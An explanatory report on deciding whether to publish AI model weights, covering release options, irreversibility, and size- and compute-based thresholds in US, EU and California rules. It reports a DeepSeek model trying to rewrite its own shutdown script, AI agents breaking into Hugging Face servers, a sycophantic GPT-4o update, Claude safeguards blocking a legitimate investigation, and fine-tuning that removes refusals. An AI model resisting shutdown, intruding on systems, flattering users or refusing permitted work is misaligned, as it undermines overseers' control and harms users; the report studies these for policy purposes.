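# Deciding whether to publish an AI model: size, capability and marginal risk as tests

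## What is decided when a model is published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. A modern language model has billions of them, and a computer can use them with a fairly short program to turn a question into an answer. Most people instead use AI through a hosted model, whose weights stay with the developer. They type into a website or an app, which sends the request to the developer's servers and shows them the answer.

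People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is usually inaccurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. The weights alone are still enough to use and modify the model.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machine or a rented one, with no connection to the developer. They can study its internal workings while it computes an answer. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose) or compress it to fit smaller hardware, and share the result. OpenAI publishes guides to running and fine-tuning its open models, the gpt-oss series.

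How much of this a person can do depends on their hardware. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a device with 16 GB of memory and the larger one on a single 80 GB graphics processor, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, before servers and electricity. They therefore distinguish release (whether a model is available) from access (whether a particular person can use it). A company or a state can afford that hardware but a hobbyist can't, though renting processors by the hour lowers the barrier.

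### The range of release options

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report* has a similar scale. The table below draws on both.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
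|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing, or read about the model | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Selected partners | Use the model by agreement with the developer | Choose the users and drop them | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| Hosted access | Send requests through an app or a programming interface | Monitor, filter, limit or end use | Midjourney, Anthropic's Claude models |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train a customised version on the developer's servers | The same, and inspect the training examples | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
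| Staged release | Use more of the system, or a larger version, at each step | Stop before the next step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Public weights | Download, run, change and share the model | Set licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |

Some developers release the training data and code as well as the weights. For the question of danger, however, the important distinction is between hosted fine-tuning and public weights. Zhang (2026) divides the spectrum at this point in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A developer can update a hosted model's filters, monitor its use, cut off a customer or shut the model down, but can do none of this to copies of published weights.

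Hosted fine-tuning comes close to publishing a model, because a customer can use it to weaken the model's refusals, and developers cannot yet reliably spot disguised harmful training examples. But the altered model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still delete it.

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and studies what happens at each one. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months while researching possible harms with outside partners. OpenAI could not take back a size it had published, but it could still decide whether to publish the next larger one. The method depends on keeping the unreleased weights secure. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted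 launch.

Restricting downloads to approved people gives only limited protection, because an approved user can send the files to somebody else and the developer may never learn of it. Solaiman still considers the restriction a useful barrier, but not one to rely on.

A developer can also change what it publishes instead of whom it publishes to. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of widely used open models, adopted rules in December 2026 under which it evaluates its online services and its downloadable models separately. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing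 its most capable model weights* (2026), a model cleared for use in the online services does not automatically qualify for download.

### Why the decision is irreversible

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identified five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

- **Broader access.** Practically anyone can obtain the weights, because restrictions on who may have them are hard to enforce.
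- **Greater customisability.** Users can adapt the model in many more ways than a hosted service permits, including ways that undo its safety training.
- **Local use.** Users can run the model on their own hardware without sending data to the developer.
- **No recall.** The developer cannot withdraw copies that people already have.
- **No monitoring.** The developer does not see what people do with the model and cannot step in.

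Two OpenAI releases show that a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt oss model card* that after release it can neither add protections nor "revoke access".

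Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users. A determined user can still get it from any copy that survives on another site, a file-sharing network or a private disk.

The lack of monitoring makes matters worse, because a developer who cannot see misuse does not know there is anything to correct. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this in part because Claude runs on a system it controls, as CBS News points out in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many people run open models through commercial hosting companies, which know what models they are serving. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange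 some monitoring with those companies, though this would not cover models run on private machines.

### Why safeguards do not survive publication

Much of what makes a hosted model safe to offer lies outside the model. Developers screen requests and answers with separate filters and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. Whoever runs the weights can leave all of this out. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports an evaluation by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. This is one behaviour in one model, but it suggests that the hosted version can be a misleading guide to how the downloaded one behaves.

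Other safeguards do come with the weights, chiefly the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who can train the model further can train the refusals away. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken them. Researchers have proposed many ways to make safety training harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues found that independent testers have generally undone these methods with modest effort, even those designed specifically to resist tampering. They think enough retraining can defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make removing them burdensome. Someone who wants to misuse a model may not need to retrain it, since Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions whose refusals somebody has already removed.

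A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this is up to ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. Even a model that knows nothing about a hazardous subject can still help with it if the user supplies the relevant texts.

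Anyone deciding whether to publish a model should therefore examine the model that a capable and ill-intentioned person could make from its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for open models. DeepSeek's new rules partly address this by requiring the company to leave out its online service's filters when it tests a model for publication.

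### What publication makes possible

The case for publishing a model rests on benefits that come from the same properties as the risks. Without those benefits, no developer should publish, because publication cannot be undone.

Research is the most direct benefit of publishing a model. Scientists who want to know how a model produces its answers need to examine its internal workings. Those who want to repeat an experiment need the same model to be available next year, and companies regularly retire hosted models. Safeguards on hosted models also make some studies impossible, such as simulations of how people behave online, which have to include abusive speech. The publication of DeepSeek R1 allowed outside researchers to do safety work on a model close to the most capable in existence at the time. To find out where a model's biases come from, however, researchers need the training data as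 well as the weights, and most developers do not release that data.

Publication also helps competition. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a small firm that starts from published weights avoids most of that expense. It can adapt the model to legal drafting, say, or to a language that the large developers neglect. But Kapoor and colleagues note that open models do little to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips, and that developers of open models generally don't get the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their products.

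Open models appeal to customers because they offer control. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own premises without handing confidential records to an outside company, and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Kapoor and colleagues add the political argument that when a few companies host all the models, those companies alone decide what a model may say, while published weights let others decide differently.

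The benefit for defence is harder to judge. When AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on leading Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Openness helped the victim in this case, but one case does not settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. In a July 2026 letter against banning open weights, more than 70 companies argued that they help defenders in general. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the letter within days. Zhang notes that an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender must cover them all, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

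### Three tests and two kinds of error

Developers and governments have used three tests to help decide whether a model should be published. A size test uses the number of parameters in the model, or the amount of computation used to train it, as a proxy for danger. A capability test measures what the model can do in fields such as biology and hacking, and compares the result with a level set in advance. A marginal-risk test estimates how much danger the release would add beyond what people can already do without the model. Kapoor and colleagues devised a six-step framework for making this comparison.

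Any of these tests can block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. A developer who wrongly holds a model back can publish it later, as OpenAI did with the larger versions of GPT-2, but a developer who wrongly publishes one cannot undo the decision. This difference is a good reason for caution in doubtful cases, but the loss from blocking a harmless model can still be large. People who may have no other way to use a capable model miss out on the research, products and defensive work they would have done in the meantime. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can point to work that never happened.

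David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Testers who find no dangerous ability may have missed one, or may have tried less hard than a later attacker will. Finding no dangerous ability is therefore less reliable evidence than finding one, yet the decision to publish, which nobody can reverse, rests on it. However, a government that required proof of safety before every release would block harmless models along with dangerous ones, because no developer could supply that proof.

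## Size as the test: parameter counts and training compute

Developers and lawmakers turned to size first, partly because it is hard to prove that a model is safe, while its size can be measured without searching for hidden abilities. Size is also known earlier. A model's abilities can't be tested until it exists, but the developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of training text before training starts, so it knows months ahead whether the model will cross a given size threshold.

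Size is also easy to check. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters from the files. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The weights contain no record of it, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's figure or estimate it themselves. However, training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, and a government can learn about those chips from sales and data centres during training.

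### Why size seemed a good guide to ability

Size became a test because it was convenient and because larger models were better. The best-known evidence that they were better comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). They measured each model's loss, a score of how badly it predicts the next token.

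The loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, text or computation, and some of the trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range. For a model with N parameters and plenty of training text, they fitted the formula

L(N) = (K / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and K is a constant that depends on the data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or about 0.95. By a similar formula, ten times as much computation, spent in the best way, lowers the loss by about 11%. The arrangement of the parameters hardly mattered. Models of equal size but very different depth and width came within a few percent of each other.

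This made size a reasonable stand-in for general quality, but a lower loss does not necessarily mean greater danger. The loss is an average over all the text in the test, so a 5% fall does not show whether a model has learned to find flaws in software. By 2022 there was evidence that particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, at sizes well below the largest models of the time. The curves also describe models that one team built in one way and trained on one kind of text, so they are a weaker guide to the difference between two companies' models.

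### GPT-2 and OPT

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the 124-million-parameter version in February, followed by the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that larger versions tended to write coherent text more reliably. OpenAI therefore expected them to be more useful for generating fake news, impersonating people in email and automating abuse on social media.

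Between release stages, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to the press coverage in February, but no direct misuse in public forums. The people discussing it seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by May. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could not show what state-sponsored groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

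Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI partners working with Cornell University, tested whether a model's size affected the harm it could do. They had three versions of GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, picked out the most readable results and asked people to judge them. People found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions both scored around 75%, statistically similar to real articles from the newspaper. In a follow-up study, Kreps and McCain replaced the hand-picking with an automatic filter and tested more of the output. Doubling the size from 774 million parameters to the largest version again added less credibility than doubling it from 355 million to 774 million.

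Detection results were less reassuring. A simple program for telling GPT-2's text from human text was right 88% of the time for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI then built a stronger detector that recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time. But fine-tuning the model also made detection harder. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly began to produce text reflecting the ideology of each.

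Meanwhile, a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because a motivated group could reproduce the model whatever OpenAI did.

OpenAI never named a parameter count above which it would not publish. It released the versions in order of size, but decided whether to go ahead with each one based on what it had learned about uses, misuse and detection. The evidence on misuse was fairly thin, since it was mostly that OpenAI had not seen any. OpenAI thought the staged release had mainly affected attackers of low and moderate skill.

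Three years later, Meta set a size limit on open publication. In May 2022 it announced OPT, a family of nine language models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Meta designed them to match GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. According to *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), Meta published the weights of every version up to 66 billion parameters. It gave the 175-billion-parameter version on request to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. The licence for the whole family ruled out commercial use.

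Zhang and colleagues wanted outside researchers to be able to study a model of GPT-3's size, which few could afford to train. They also wanted to save others the energy of repeating the work. They estimated that training the largest OPT model emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with a published estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3. They restricted access so that people would measure the model's faults before anyone built products on it. The model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and Meta had added no measures against this because its main aim was to replicate GPT-3.

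In explaining its release policy, Meta cited no measurement showing that the 175-billion-parameter model was more dangerous than the 66-billion one. The line between them seems to reflect a general judgement that the largest model deserved more care. Such judgements can shift quickly. The 66-billion model that Meta let anyone download was 44 times the size of the GPT-2 version that OpenAI had held back for nine months. In 2024 Meta published the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters.

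### From parameters to training compute

A parameter count leaves out how long the developer trained the model. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly if one learned from a hundred times as much text. Training compute reflects both parameter count and length of training, and a simple rule can estimate it.

To process one token, a computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes about two operations per parameter, or 2N for a model with N parameters. To learn from the token, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work again, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token. Kaplan and colleagues used this figure, and multiplying it by the number of training tokens, D, gives the usual estimate of training compute, C:

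C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule ignores some smaller computations, such as relating each token to the ones before it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the rule also makes parameters and text interchangeable. For a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small model on more.

The rule is easy to apply to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, because the model is dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Meta first trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros). Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same figure.

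DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of separate blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Since the unused parameters require almost no computation, N in the formula should be the 37 billion active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data that compares many open models, follows the same convention. This gives a training compute of 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

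Chip time provides a check on this. DeepSeek's main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time requires about 340 trillion operations per second from each chip, which is plausible for DeepSeek's Nvidia H800s. If N were the full 671 billion, each chip would have needed to perform about 6,200 trillion operations per second, which is more than an H800 can do. The later stages of training added less than 5% to the chip time, so leaving them out makes little difference.

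The table compares the pair with four other models. The figures for the three oldest come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B come from *UberWeb*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | All | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | All | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
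| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | All | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | All | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 8 billion | All | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Parameter count and training compute rank Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 in opposite orders. DeepSeek-V3 has about 1.7 times as many parameters, but Meta used more than 11 times as much computation to train Llama. A rule against publishing models with more than 500 billion parameters would block DeepSeek-V3 and allow Llama, while a rule against publishing those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would do the reverse. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took about five times as much computation to train.

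DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better than Llama on benchmarks. DeepSeek reports that it scored 59.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while Meta reports 51.1 for Llama. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the scores were 75.9 and 73.3. The companies ran their own tests, so small differences mean little, but Llama's far greater training compute did not make it the more capable model. Ranking by parameter count puts these two models in the right order, but it would wrongly place Gopher above Chinchilla, which outperformed it with a quarter of the parameters.

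The two numbers are better guides to who can run a model at home and who can afford to train one. The total parameter count determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model. Training compute roughly reflects spending. DeepSeek put the rental cost of its chips at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments, and at the same rate 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million. A lawmaker who sets a compute threshold is therefore also choosing how much a developer must be able to spend before the law applies to it. This helps explain why lawmakers have mostly preferred compute to parameters, since a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

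### The lines in American federal policy

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) used both measures. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, works in many contexts and has "at least tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control.

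The order's definition therefore required both size and a dangerous ability. It excluded large models without such an ability and small models with one. Developers could not avoid the definition by adding refusals or filters, because it also covered models with those safeguards. This rule suits open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the order's reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. These models can be much smaller than general language models, and their subject is closer to one of the dangers the order named. The lower threshold implied that the same amount of compute can carry different risks depending on the training data.

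A company above either line had to tell the federal government its training plans, who owned and held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days, had to report those clusters. These rules did not stop a company from publishing weights. The order only commissioned a Commerce Department study of that question, which ended in 2024 without recommending restrictions for the time being.

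That study also contains an example of harm that a size line misses. According to *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a part of the study by NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, people use open models well below the order's parameter line to make sexual images of children, and of adults who have not consented. NTIA took that line to be 10 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, came in sizes from 800 million to 8 billion. The order's line was meant for weapons, hacking and loss of control, so missing these images is not quite a failure given that purpose, but a model below the line could still do serious harm.

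President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His June 2026 order on advanced AI selects models by their hacking ability instead of their size, and companies take part voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The European Union's two lines

Under the EU's AI Act, one compute threshold brings a model within the rules and a higher one adds duties. The European Commission set the lower threshold in guidelines issued in July 2025. A model normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if its developer trained it with at least 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It must also be able to perform a wide range of tasks. The figure is only indicative, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*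 (2025), so a model trained with less compute can still count if it is general enough. GPT-3, from 2020, would have exceeded the threshold.

The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses open-source developers from the first two duties, but not from those on copyright and training data. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely.

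The higher threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says it is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then making. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

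Crossing this line also ends the open-source exemption. A developer that publishes its weights then has the same documentation duties as one that keeps them private, as well as all the duties for systemic risk. Losing the exemption might have made no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta's licence restricts some uses and so probably would not have qualified. But a developer with a truly open licence would take on considerably more duties by training a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^24.

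Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a model below the compute line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3, at a third of the compute line, would fall outside the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it. Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary.

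None of the EU's thresholds forbids publication, but the duty to reduce systemic risks could strongly affect open-weight developers, who cannot monitor users or block accounts. If a developer found a serious risk that it could not remove from the weights, its only way to comply might be to keep them private. It would then be withholding the model because of what the evaluation found, and the size threshold would only have made that evaluation compulsory.

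### California's SB 53

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's order. The count includes computation the developer later uses to fine-tune or otherwise modify the model, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training.

Before a developer releases a new model above the line, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Publishing the weights counts as a release. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and summarise the results of its risk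 assessments when it releases a model. A developer of this size can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of these rules.

Because of the revenue condition, two companies could publish equally large models and face different duties. This spares a smaller company some expense, but an attacker could obtain its weights just as easily. The law cannot stop either release on grounds of size. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy to use, with companies designing their own precautions and public bodies checking their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

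The table shows where Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 would fall if each line applied to them.

| Line | What crossing it triggers | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of billions of parameters (US order, revoked) | Meets the size part of the "dual-use" definition | Above | Above |
| 10^26 FLOP (US order, revoked) | Reports to the federal government | Below | Below |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | Public report and incident reports, with a safety framework for large companies | Below | Below |
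| 10^23 FLOP (EU guidelines) | Documentation, copyright and training-data duties, with a partial open-source exemption | Above | Above |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security, with no open-source exemption | Above | Below |

Only the EU's higher line, 10^25 FLOP, separates Llama 3.1 405B from DeepSeek's model, and it places the heavier duties on Llama, which scored slightly lower in the tests of ability. This matters less for a rule that triggers an evaluation than it would for a ban. A developer that has to evaluate a harmless model loses some time and money, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below the line. A ban at the same line would have kept Llama 3.1 405B from the public while letting DeepSeek publish a model at least as capable.

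## Why a size threshold loses its meaning

Five months after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek matched its scores with less than a tenth of the training compute. Gaps like this grow with time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation and users can make a model more capable after training. The models below a fixed legal threshold in parameters or FLOP therefore improve every year.

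### Better training methods and data

Researchers measure this progress by tracking how much training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They set a low bar of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses. Among major developers, the minimum compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, although one unusual model can change this measure a lot because it depends on the most compute-efficient model at each date. Mertens and colleagues also found that models from the same company and period can differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into benchmark scores.

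Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute, F, by the formula

C = k × ln(F) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, k is how strongly ability responds to compute, and b reflects the quality of the training methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in the same way within each generation. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same C a year later can therefore let ln(F) fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls roughly sixfold each year.

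This estimate is rough, mainly because k is hard to estimate. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold yearly fall, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a 20-fold fall. The full range runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall.

Anson Ho argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, that most of the gain comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and synthetic text written by other models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

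### The same ability two years later

A sixfold yearly fall means that the compute needed for a fixed ability halves every N months, where

N = 12 × ln(2) / ln(6) ≈ 4.6

Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, exactly at the EU's higher line. After t months, a developer can reproduce the ability with

F(t) = 10^25 × 2^(−t/N)

Over two years, the compute halves about 5.2 times, falling by a factor of 36 to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is slightly less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At the rental price DeepSeek reported for its chips, the cost of the training run falls from about $17 million to less than $500,000.

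Other estimates of N differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Anson Ho's personal best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is a tenfold fall each year, including gains from later stages of training. The fastest estimate here comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, and its author forecast a lower rate, about 20-fold, for the following year.

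| Estimate | Yearly fall | Halving time | Fall over two years | Compute then needed (from 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 7× | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 4.6 months | 36× | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Anson Ho's personal best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 100× | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.0 months | 3,600× | 2.8 × 10^21 |

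The sixfold figure could be too low for judging a threshold, because Ho and colleagues left out models that learned from stronger ones, and a regulator has to consider whichever route to an ability takes the least compute. The figure could also be too high for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in training that help large runs more than small ones. Anson Ho calculates from its results that the compute needed falls only 2.23-fold a year for training runs of 10^23 FLOP, though this extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller. Even at that rate, the ability would need about a fifth of the threshold's compute after two years.

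Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at fivefold a year since 2020, or 25-fold in two years. A fixed threshold that once covered only the few leading models will soon cover many that are well behind the leaders, while missing small models that have become as capable as the earlier leaders.

### Copying a stronger model

A developer can save compute by training a small model on the answers of a strong one, a method usually known as distillation. DeepSeek did this with R1, its 2025 reasoning model, which has the same 671 billion parameters as DeepSeek-V3. It trained several of Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results:

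| Model | Parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model, which is below even the 10-billion-parameter threshold in Biden's order, was nearly as good as R1 at mathematics but much worse at science.

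About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule, and generating them takes roughly 3 × 10^20 more. A recital in the EU AI Act suggests counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, but even with that included, the total is about a ten-thousandth of the Act's higher threshold. Nearly all the computation behind the copied skill went into training R1, which is not counted in the small model's total.

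Anson Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's comparison, guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold when a developer wants a broad range of abilities, and by much more when the developer wants only one. Ho would be surprised if a model 100 times smaller than its teacher kept all of the teacher's abilities. Such a model could still be misused, however, since an attacker may need only one of them.

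### Gains after training

A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights if the user lets it work for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much compute when running a model is worth about as much as multiplying its training compute by 10^0.7, or roughly five. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual compute at the time of use would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) FLOP, or nearly 10^27. That is above every threshold in American or European law, but the model's training compute is still 10^24 FLOP.

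*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much better models get at hacking when they can process more tokens. AISI estimated the longest task that a model can finish 80% of the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this from about 2 hours to 14 for the leading models. In separate tests on simulated networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, processing 50 million tokens takes roughly 4 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of its training compute.

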